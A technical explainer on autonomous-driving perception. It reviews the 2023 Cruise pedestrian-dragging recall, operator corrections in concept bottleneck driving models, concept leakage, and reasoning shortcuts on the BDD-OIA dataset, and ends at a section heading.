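On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the collision detection subsystem and states that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". According to the report, the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

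Cruise updated only the collision detection subsystem and stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Unlike Uber's re-run, this comparison comes close to changing only one thing. If replacing only the collision detector keeps the car still, then the detector's output helped cause the car to move in this scene, and preventing the dragging did not require repairing the pedestrian classifier.

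But the filing doesn't explain what the update changed. It may have corrected the label by improving the estimate of where an impact occurred, or it may have made the label matter less by keeping the car still after any collision with a pedestrian, wherever the impact was. Either change would have kept the car still in this crash, so the stated result doesn't show which one Cruise made. *Five views into the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) found little detail about the changes on Cruise's safety page as late as June 2024. The recall report also leaves out the map error. A successful repair to the collision detector doesn't show that this error was harmless, because a correct map might also have kept the car still.

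Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so the estimate depends heavily on simulation.

### Could the car have avoided her?

Cruise says that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman and that the Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the collision. Exponent is more cautious. It says that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

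Exponent's own figures make the first of those claims hard to accept. It calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, with the car 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) away, would have avoided contact. She landed in the lane at that same instant, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to brake immediately. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres away, by a rough calculation from its recorded speeds. Even if it had taken a full second to respond to that first collision, it would have stopped about 9 metres short of her.

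The car did not respond because its software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. Koopman criticises this because, 4.8 seconds before the second impact, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. He also objects that the car in effect stopped accounting for a person who had just been hit a few feet away. The car sped up slightly, then finally braked for an unlabelled obstacle.

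Earlier, the Cruise car had correctly labelled the woman and was tracking her as she crossed its lane, but it still accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. She did clear the lane in time. Koopman thinks the car may nonetheless have breached California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. That is arguable, because the rule he quotes requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety.

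Koopman and Exponent largely agree about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman credits the software with stopping for an obstacle it couldn't identify, and with halting the pullover when the wheels behaved oddly. His main criticism is that the car was allowed to decide on its own to move after hitting something that its rules treated as a person. He argues that any such system will encounter map errors and blocked sensors, so it should establish where everyone is, including anyone under the car, before it moves.

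Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. That seems right, provided the operators had been told to look for the pedestrian and had the authority to hold the car. They were connected within seconds, and a short wait would have kept the car still whether or not its collision label was correct.

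## Concept bottleneck driving models: what happens when an operator corrects a label

Ideally, a remote operator who notices a wrong label could overwrite it, and the car would act on the correction. Concept bottleneck models allow this because they compute the decision from the concepts alone.

In experiments on x-rays and bird photographs, such corrections often made models more accurate. But they made some models worse because of leakage, which is when the number for a label also encodes information beyond the label itself. Correcting the label erases that extra information.

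### Training a model to decide from concepts

Koh and colleagues write their two-stage design as x → c → y, where a network g predicts the concepts c from the image x and a network f computes the output y from c. The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the correct output. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict concepts from images, and f separately learns to compute the output from the true concepts. When the model is in use, f receives g's predictions instead.
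- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets training distort the concepts if that improves the output.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee x-rays. On bird photographs, the joint model used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell 200 species apart. It misnamed 20 per cent of the photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

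To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale of 0 to 3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction and the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its f had learned from true concepts. Corrections also helped with birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

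Corrections made one x-ray model slightly worse, a joint model with λ set to 0.01 whose concepts had drifted from their intended meanings. Corrections also helped less when f, the part of the model that predicts the output from the concepts, was linear than when it was a small neural network. The two had been about equally accurate before the corrections, and Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. A model's accuracy without corrections is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to an operator's corrections.

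These results are also optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge for the bird experiments. A real operator can make one, as the Waymo agent in Austin did by answering "No" about the school bus.

### Two driving versions

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, built a version for street scenes from BDD-OIA, a set of driving videos with labels for actions and the reasons for them. The model decides which of four actions are appropriate: forward, stop, left or right. It has 21 named concepts, such as "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car", and nine unnamed ones that the network works out for itself during training. It computes the score for an action as a weighted sum,

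score = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θ₃₀(x)c₃₀(x),

where each c is a concept's value and each θ is its weight.

An operator can overwrite the 21 named values, but not the nine unnamed values or the weights, which the network computes anew for each image. Suppose the model wrongly outputs "traffic light is red" and an operator sets that concept to 0. The effect on the score depends on the concept's weight, which the model computed from the same image it mislabeled. If that weight is close to zero, the correction barely changes the score.

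The unnamed values may also duplicate the label's information. Sawada and Nakamura found one that responded to a traffic sign, signals and the cars in front all at once. After the operator clears "traffic light is red", a value like that could still make the model more likely to stop. Koh and colleagues had warned that any direct route from the image to the output might carry the same concept a person is trying to correct.

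The extra concepts improved the model. Its average F1 score (from 0 to 1, lowered by both misses and false alarms) rose from 0.61 to 0.66 for the actions and from 0.29 to 0.34 for the named concepts. But 0.34 is low, so an operator would have many labels to correct. Sawada and Nakamura did not report testing any corrections.

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that predicts the steering angle and the gap to the vehicle ahead from video. Its concepts are 643 short descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway", taken from the language model GPT-3.5 and from human notes on driving scenes. A pretrained model scores how closely each video frame matches each description, and a second network turns the sequence of scores into a prediction.

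A person could overwrite any of the 643 scores. But the second network also receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead, and these inputs bypass the concepts. If an operator clears "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity", the network still receives the last measured gap, which is very close to the quantity it is trained to predict.

The descriptions may matter less than their names suggest. On the mostly motorway dataset, 100 randomly chosen descriptions gave less than a quarter of the gap error that all 643 did. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the descriptions were near-duplicates or too fine-grained for small images. That may be right, but it's also possible that the model relied heavily on the measured gaps and that almost any 100 descriptions would have worked. Running the model without the measured gaps would help settle this.

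Echterhoff and colleagues leave test-time corrections to future work. Correcting this model would be awkward in practice. Its scores measure similarity, so it is unclear what number an operator should enter for "true". Similar descriptions also overlap, and an operator who clears "a pedestrian crossing" may leave "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk" in place. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that most bottleneck models treat concepts as independent, so correcting one does not update the others. Their model arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, so correcting one also changes the concepts that depend on it.

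### How "car" comes to mean "near car"

Even without a bypass, a correction can do more than the operator intends. In an invented example, a jointly trained model decides how hard to brake, and one of its concepts is "obstacle: car". The training data mark this concept as 1 whenever there is a car ahead, at any distance, and no other concept describes distance.

The right amount of braking does depend on distance. Training can therefore reduce the braking error by letting the score for "car" vary with distance. Suppose it settles at 0.62 for a car 60 metres ahead and 0.94 for a car 12 metres ahead. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct detections of a car. The decision layer, f, then learns the rule

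braking = 12.5 × (score − 0.62) m/s²,

with no braking for scores below 0.62.

| Scene | Score for "car" | Braking | Braking after an operator sets the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 60 m ahead | 0.62 | 0 | 4.75 m/s² |
| Car 12 m ahead | 0.94 | 4 m/s² | 4.75 m/s² |

The screen correctly shows "obstacle: car" in both scenes. Suppose an operator sees that the distant car scores only 0.62 and sets the score to 1 to confirm that it is a car. The label is still correct, but the autonomous vehicle now brakes hard for a car 60 metres away. The score rises as the distance shrinks, and if it keeps rising linearly, a score of 1 corresponds to a car 3 metres ahead. The decision layer therefore responds to the operator's confirmation as if a collision were imminent.

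This label passes the test for causal use because changing it alone changes the braking. But the braking changes because the score also encodes distance, which a tester who tried only 0 and 1 would not discover.

Koh and colleagues avoided extreme values in their bird models by setting each corrected score near the top or bottom of its usual range, at the 95th or 5th percentile. That would help only a little here, because the top of the usual range is about 0.94, which still means a nearby car and produces braking of about 4 m/s².

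Leakage can also occur in sequential training, even though g is trained only to predict the concepts. For example, g may be less confident about small, distant cars, and f, which is trained on g's predictions, can learn to treat low confidence as a sign of distance. Independent training prevents this because f is trained only on labels that are zero or one.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports extreme leakage in a joint model that identifies bird species. With λ at 0.01, the model identified the right species in 82 per cent of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1 per cent. That is a strict test, but a model without leakage passed it in 68 per cent of photographs. When the researchers corrected the attributes, the accuracy of the sequential and joint models quickly deteriorated. Sawada and Nakamura trained their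 driving model jointly, so its named concepts may leak too.

### Measuring the leak

Researchers have since developed ways to measure leakage, though the experiments described below used synthetic data, photographs of birds and other everyday subjects, or news articles, and not driving scenes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept:

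CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉ is the model's score for the concept, c is the true label and y is the correct output. H(y) is the uncertainty about the output, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. CTL measures how much more knowing the model's score reduces uncertainty about the output than knowing the true label would.

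In the braking example, suppose a third of scenes have no car, a third have a distant car and a third have a near one, and that braking is right only for the near car. The uncertainty about whether to brake is 0.92 bits. The true label "car" removes 0.25 bits, or 27 per cent of the uncertainty, because braking is never right when there is no car. The leaky score removes all 0.92 bits. CTL is therefore 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, where 0 means no leakage and 1 is the maximum.

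An interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. This leakage score would rise if, for instance, the score for "obstacle: car" carried more information about "traffic light is red" than the true labels would.

Parisini and colleagues tested the two leakage scores by correcting every concept in a range of models and measuring how far each model's accuracy fell short of what the true concepts allowed. Across six synthetic datasets, the correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.48 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. Both scores are useful predictors, though the weakest correlations were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

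Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal the problem at all. Two of the researchers' models scored 100 per cent on both the concepts and the task. After the researchers corrected every concept, one model still scored 100 per cent on the task, but the other was right only about a third of the time. The predicted concepts were already correct, so the corrections changed only the decimals in their scores.

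Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bad response to correction is a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck model, but that a good response does not rule it out. A driving model may therefore still have leakage even if it behaves sensibly after someone corrects a few labels.

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a measure, irrelevant concept contribution, to detect decisions that rely on irrelevant concepts. In driving, an example might be a decision to stop that depends on a concept about the weather. The paper reports that image classifiers can match the best existing accuracy using only relevant concepts.

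In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) use a measure of concepts-task leakage as a penalty during training. The model is penalised when a concept score reveals more about the output than the true concept would. It is also penalised when the score reveals less, so it can't avoid the penalty by making its concepts uninformative. They report a large reduction in leakage on news articles with photographs, with accuracy close to that of models without a bottleneck.

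### Corrections in unfamiliar scenes

Some models respond worst to corrections in unusual scenes, which is when a car is most likely to need a person's help. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) studies models that deliberately let extra information bypass the concepts to improve accuracy. One common type, the concept embedding model, represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single score. For each concept, the model computes two lists from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them.

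The researchers added speckled noise to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept correct, the concept embedding model was much less accurate on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones. The correction selected the right list of numbers for each concept, but the noise had already corrupted those numbers, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

Plain bottleneck models did not have this problem, because a correction replaces the whole concept with a constant. Once a person has corrected every concept, the noisy image no longer affects the output.

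An operator could probably correct a label in Sawada and Nakamura's driving model and still get a bad decision, because the model would still compute its unnamed values and its weights from the image. For example, if fog or a dirty lens made the model miss a red light, the decision could still be bad after the operator restored the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a remedy called MixCEM. It represents each concept as the sum of a part that is the same for every image and a part specific to the image. It multiplies the image-specific part by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p. At p = 0.5, H(p) is 1 and the image-specific part disappears, while at p = 0.99, H(p) is 0.08 and 92 per cent of it remains. Models tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so the scaling is meant to shrink the image-specific part when it is least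 reliable.

When labels were corrected on noisy images, MixCEM did much better than the other models that let extra information through. Without corrections, noise still lowered its accuracy sharply. In a bird task with only a quarter of the concepts, its accuracy fell from about 75 per cent on clean photographs to 30 per cent when noise affected 5 per cent of the pixels. The concept embedding model's accuracy at that noise level was 24 per cent.

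The remedy also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If the model confidently mistakes an overturned lorry for open road, most of the misleading information will get through. The researchers note that people can't correct a concept if the image is too poor for them to recognise it either. Even when people can make corrections, accuracy does not always return to its normal level.

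### Looking at the wrong part of the image

A concept can also be unreliable because the model predicts it from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concept predictions depend on the relevant part of an image. The researchers altered irrelevant parts in the most disruptive way they could find, compared different images with the same true concept, and masked particular regions. Many models failed these tests.

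In a 2024 version of the same paper, masking a bird's belly affected the model's predictions about the belly no more than its predictions about the back or the forehead. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed the concept accuracy of two newer kinds of model by at most 3.5 percentage points.

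Sawada and Nakamura mapped the image areas that most influenced each concept in a driving model. The maps for "obstacle: car" and "traffic light is red" highlighted sensible areas when the model used features from a network trained to detect objects on the road, but not when it used features from a network trained on general photographs. This suggests that the choice of network matters, but a few example maps are weaker evidence than masking the traffic light and checking whether the label changes.

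### Would yes-or-no concepts solve the problem?

An obvious response to leakage is to pass only zeros and ones to the decision layer. The label for a car would then be 1 whether the car was near or far, so it could not encode distance, and an operator who confirmed it would change nothing.

This works well if the concepts cover everything the decision needs. In the bird experiments by Havasi and colleagues, a model with these "hard" concepts identified the species correctly 79.5 per cent of the time, against 82.7 per cent for the best leaky model, and it got the full list of attributes right far more often. Much of the gap came from predicting each concept separately, which ignores that some combinations are impossible. When the model instead predicted concepts one after another, each taking account of the earlier ones, its accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent and it responded best to corrections.

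Hard concepts perform much worse when the list omits something important. In the braking example, the decision layer would receive a 1 for both cars. If near and distant cars were equally common, the rule with the smallest squared error would brake at 2 m/s² for both, although the near car requires 4 m/s² and the distant one requires no braking. Parisini and colleagues measured the same effect by removing about a third of the concepts from three synthetic datasets, which reduced the accuracy attainable from the true concepts from 100 per cent to 79, 75 and 66 per cent.

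*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues from such cases that some leakage is necessary. With only 22 of the bird concepts available, a model designed not to leak reached 48 per cent accuracy, while one with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73 per cent. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training added a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. That taught it to use the corrected concepts and keep the additional information elsewhere.

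The leaky model even seemed to use the named concepts much as the non-leaky model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and the two models shared 4.3 of them on average. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage need not make corrections useless. The evidence is less reassuring for driving, since Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that unfamiliar inputs can severely weaken corrections in leaky models. People reading the named concepts would also see only part of what produced the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga fairly replies that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain a decision in a non-leaky model either. But if a non-leaky model brakes wrongly because it lacks the distance, an investigator can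 at least tell that the distance was missing.

When the missing information has a name, it is better to add it to the list of concepts. If the braking model had a separate concept for distance in metres, an operator could confirm "car" without changing how far away the car appeared to be. Some information will always be hard to name, so Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which the developer can leave out when a decision must rest on named concepts alone. Corrections stayed effective, contrary to Koh and colleagues' warning, although in the bird task they helped less when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected.

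Havasi and colleagues also estimate how complete a list of concepts is by dividing the information that the named concepts give about the output by the information that the concepts and the image give together. For the braking model, whose only named concept is "car", this is 0.25/0.92, or 27 per cent. Even if an operator corrected that label perfectly every time, most of the braking decision would still depend on information that isn't shown on the screen.

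## Right decision, wrong meaning: reasoning shortcuts in driving data

Leakage makes a correct label carry extra information. In a reasoning shortcut, the model instead learns the wrong meaning for a label but still makes the right decisions in training. This can happen even if the label is strictly zero or one and the list of concepts is complete. For example, a model may output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian ahead. A car should stop for both, so nobody watching it would notice anything wrong.

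### The dataset and its rules

Researchers have studied shortcuts in driving mainly on BDD-OIA, the dataset behind Sawada and Nakamura's model. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced the dataset, which contains 22,924 five-second dashcam clips. According to *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the original procedure uses only the last frame of each clip. Annotators marked which of the four actions suited each scene and gave reasons from 21 categories.

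Later researchers treated the 21 categories as yes-or-no concepts and wrote logical rules to connect them to the actions. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the main ones:

- green light or moving traffic ahead or clear road ⇒ forward
- red light or stop sign or obstacle ⇒ stop
- stop ⇒ not forward

Other rules link the concepts to each other. For example, a light can't be both red and green.

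In these neuro-symbolic models, a neural network predicts the concepts from the frame, and the rules then determine the action. They resemble concept bottleneck models, except that people write the rules in advance and the training data usually labels only the correct actions. The network has to learn what "red light" means from whether the car should have stopped.

### How a red light and a pedestrian change places

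*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified driving task with three concepts: red light, green light and pedestrian. The car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise goes.

Suppose two models have learned wrong meanings. The swapped model outputs "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians. The merged model outputs "red light" for both and never outputs "pedestrian". The table covers every possible scene, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

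| Red light | Green light | Pedestrian | Correct action | Swapped model's labels | Merged model's labels | Action of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | go | none | none | go |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | go | green light | green light | go |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | stop | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | stop | red light | red light | stop |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stop | green light, red light | green light, red light | stop |
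| 1 | 0 | 1 | stop | pedestrian, red light | red light | stop |

Both models make the correct decision every time. The fifth row would break the full BDD-OIA rules, which don't allow a light to be red and green at once. But a model could satisfy that rule by leaving out "green light" whenever a pedestrian appears, so the extra rule changes the shortcut without removing it.

Training doesn't favor the correct model over the swapped one. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, calculates the probability of an action by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability of stopping is then 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. If the network swaps the two numbers, the result is still 0.92. The training loss depends only on the probability of the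 correct action, so it is the same for both versions.

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the possible shortcuts by finding every mapping from true concepts to predicted ones that keeps all the training decisions correct. If we leave out the green light, an empty scene must produce no labels, but each of the three scenes that require a stop (red light, pedestrian, or both) can produce the labels for any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which only one is right.

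More data of the same kind would not reduce this number, because the count is already based on training data that includes every combination. The researchers confirmed this on a small logic puzzle with three yes-or-no concepts. They gave three types of neuro-symbolic model every possible example, collected 30 near-perfect models of each type, and found that all 90 had learned a shortcut.

A swap works because the rule is symmetrical, so exchanging the two names leaves it unchanged. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no concepts, symmetries explain every alternative solution only if the solutions form an affine coset, a type of set whose size is always a power of two (1, 2, 4 and so on). Three label combinations lead to "stop" here, so symmetry can't explain all the shortcuts, and the merged model is one of the exceptions. A tester who checks only for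 swapped labels could miss it.

### A label that works under the wrong name

Unlike the idle labels of an end-to-end planner, these labels affect the car's decisions. When there is a pedestrian and no traffic light, both models stop because "red light" is 1. If a tester changes it to 0, the car goes. The label is therefore faithful to how the model decides, and its only failure is that its learned meaning doesn't match its name.

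This makes an operator's correction more dangerous than it would be if the label had no effect on the car's decisions. Suppose a remote operator sees "red light" on the screen and a pedestrian in the camera view, but no red light. The operator sensibly clears the false label, and the car drives at the pedestrian.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that formal checks can fail in a similar way. Engineers might prove that the software always stops when "pedestrian" is 1. In the merged model, that proof would be valid but useless, because "pedestrian" is never 1.

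### When the rule changes

The shortcut becomes visible when the two concepts call for different actions. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the perception network in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and there is no red light. Both faulty models output "red light" = 1 and "pedestrian" = 0. Under the ordinary rule, the ambulance stops. Under the emergency rule, "red light" no longer matters and "pedestrian" is 0, so the ambulance drives on.

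| Scene in an emergency | Correct action | Swapped model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| red light only | go | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | go | go |
| red light and pedestrian | stop | stop | go |

The merged model is the more dangerous of the two because it never stops for a pedestrian in an emergency. But it handles a red light at an empty junction correctly, so a test of the new rule without pedestrians would not reveal the problem.

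By the same count, training on both rules at once would reduce the 27 possible mappings to four, and "pedestrian" has the right meaning in all four. "Red light" can still be wrong when a pedestrian is present, because the ambulance must then stop whether or not the light is red. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog learned almost no digits correctly when it had to predict only their sums, but nearly all of them when it had to predict both sums and products. For driving, this remedy requires training scenes with the correct emergency action, and engineers must think of the exception in advance.

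### Action scores and concept scores

Nobody has directly counted how many models trained on BDD-OIA learn shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues built a tool that counts the possible shortcuts before training, but BDD-OIA does not meet the tool's technical assumptions. Researchers instead compare how well a model predicts actions with how well it predicts concepts. The F1 scores below come from Marconato and colleagues.

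| Model on BDD-OIA | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions and concepts | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| DeepProbLog's rules, with a network trained on concepts only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's model | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Of the three DeepProbLog versions, the one trained only on actions chose actions best but identified concepts much less accurately than the others. A team selecting a version by its driving decisions would therefore have chosen the one with the least trustworthy labels. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, with scores of 0.72 for actions and 0.34 for concepts.

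Poor recognition can also lower a concept score, and it probably explains why even the models trained on concepts reached only about 0.6. But the network could clearly do better than 0.39 when its training included concept labels. For some actions, the model trained only on actions also gave every scene the same combination of labels, as one would expect from a shortcut.

Concept scores from different papers are hard to compare. Sawada and Nakamura reported 0.34 for their own model, compared with 0.62 here. The scores probably differ because the two papers average them differently.

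BDD-OIA also has no emergency scenes to test the ambulance rule on, so Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same actions and concepts. Their program picks an action, then concepts that lead to it, and renders a 3D traffic scene that contains them. They trained five types of model on the ordinary rules and tested them again with the emergency exception.

| Model on SDD-OIA | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
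|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (rules made approximate) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, pretrained on images and captions | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model got worse when the rule changed. Shortcuts are a likely cause for DeepProbLog, since its actions depend only on its concepts and the rules. But the table is weak evidence of how much harm shortcuts do in general. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score, yet its performance dropped the least, while the ordinary network had almost the same concept score and dropped the most. Neither network has a written rule to update, and the researchers recovered the networks' concepts from internal values afterwards, so those concepts may have played no part in the decisions. Running DeepProbLog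 on the emergency scenes with the true concepts filled in would separate the harm from wrong concepts from other difficulties in the new scenes.

### What "pedestrian" records in BDD-OIA

The human annotations have a similar problem. The "pedestrian" label records whether a person thought pedestrians had caused the stop, rather than whether any were present. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares two BDD-OIA frames in which pedestrians are crossing the street. In one, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the annotation includes "pedestrian". In the other, the traffic light is also red, and the annotation leaves the pedestrians out.

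This made sense for the dataset's original purpose. The 2020 paper called the 21 categories explanations, and a pedestrian who doesn't affect the decision doesn't explain it. It became a problem when later researchers reused the explanations as a record of what was on the road. Bortolotti and colleagues, for instance, describe them as concepts "indicating the presence of different obstacles".

The two meanings give very different counts. BDD-OIA frames contain 8.0 pedestrians on average, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia count "obstacle: person" in only 116 of 16,080 training frames, or 0.7 per cent. Many of those pedestrians were presumably on the pavement and in nobody's way, which would explain part of the gap.

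Other categories look unreliable too. "Obstacle: rider" appears in 3,703 training frames and "obstacle: car" in only 171, which is implausible for city traffic with nearly 12 vehicles per frame. The names may be on the wrong columns. In one frame marked "rider", the rider has already moved away, so the reason for the annotation is visible only earlier in the clip. Some frames are marked both "forward" and "stop", a combination the rules forbid.

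Suppose a model learns these annotations perfectly. At a red light with a pedestrian crossing, it outputs "red light" and leaves out "pedestrian", just as the annotators did. Its concept score is perfect, so by the usual definition it has no reasoning shortcut. Yet under the emergency rule, the ambulance would drive at the pedestrian. If such a model ran in a real car and "pedestrian" were missing from the log, we could not conclude that the software had failed to detect the person.

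The annotations also make concept scores harder to interpret, because a model that correctly labelled every pedestrian in the road would be penalised for it. But the annotations can't explain the whole gap between action and concept scores, because concept scores were still low in SDD-OIA, where a program determines what each scene contains.

### Supplying the meaning directly

The most reliable remedy is to train the network on the correct concepts as well as the correct actions. If the annotations cover every concept in every combination, only the correct mapping fits them. On BDD-OIA, adding concept training raised the concept score from 0.39 to 0.61 and lowered the action score from 0.71 to 0.68. A manufacturer that trains its pedestrian detector on annotated pedestrians is therefore unlikely to end up with the simple swap, as long as the annotations record whether pedestrians are present.

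Fully annotating BDD-OIA's 16,082 training frames is expensive because it takes more than 330,000 yes-or-no answers, and those answers have to be accurate. In many frames where a left turn was possible, annotators marked the concepts needed for it as absent. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to do the same, including those trained on concept labels. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes removing duplicates and frames with missing or empty annotations, which left 7,946 training images, about half the usual number.

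Another option, which needs no annotations, is a penalty that pushes the network to use all its concept values about equally often. This raised the concept score to 0.48 without hurting the actions, but the model still gave many different scenes the same labels. The penalty is also wrong for rare concepts. For example, it pushes the network to predict that a pedestrian is in the way about half the time, when this rarely happens.

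### Admitting doubt about a label

BEARS, a method from the 2024 paper of the same name, leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make the model less confident about the labels they affect. It trains several networks, typically five to ten, to choose the correct actions while assigning different labels from one another, then averages their outputs. If one network outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and another outputs "pedestrian" for both, the average is 0.5 for each label. Both networks label green lights the same way, so the average for "green light" stays close to 0 or 1.

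Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For all the concepts together, BEARS reduced this error from 84 to 58 per cent, while an ordinary set of independently trained networks reduced it only to 79 per cent. The improvement was much larger for smaller groups of concepts. For the concepts that determine whether the car goes forward or stops, the error fell from 75 to 14 per cent.

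This could prevent the ambulance accident if the driving rule took the uncertainty into account. For example, an ambulance that stopped whenever the probability of "pedestrian" was above 0.2 would stop at 0.5, but one that rounded each label to zero or one might still drive on. BEARS also can't detect a shortcut that all its networks share, and training time grows with the number of networks. The remaining error of 58 per cent is large, although some of it may come from the annotations, since a network that confidently labels a pedestrian missing from them is counted as wrong.

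Uncertainty estimates can also help people choose which examples to annotate first. In a puzzle with coloured shapes, annotating the 50 objects with the most uncertain BEARS predictions raised concept accuracy above 90 per cent. Accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent when objects were chosen at random or by an ordinary model's uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues did not report this test on driving scenes.

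### Learning from a few examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to teach a network the right meanings with far fewer annotations. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, then averages the lists for a few annotated examples of each concept to get that concept's prototype. It labels a new image by the prototypes closest to it, so a pedestrian should be labeled "pedestrian" even if "red light" would produce the same action.

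With handwritten digits, one example of each digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96. With driving scenes, 126 annotated images raised it only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be partly chance. The action score fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

The clearest improvement was in concept collapse, roughly the share of possible label combinations that a model never uses, which fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The prototypes stopped the network from giving most scenes the same few labels. But low collapse doesn't show that the labels are right, because a network that assigned labels at random would also use many combinations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia present the BDD-OIA result as a success against shortcuts. That seems too generous, because the model's concept score is still only 0.16 and it chooses worse actions than before.

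## Concept labels on a real Motional car

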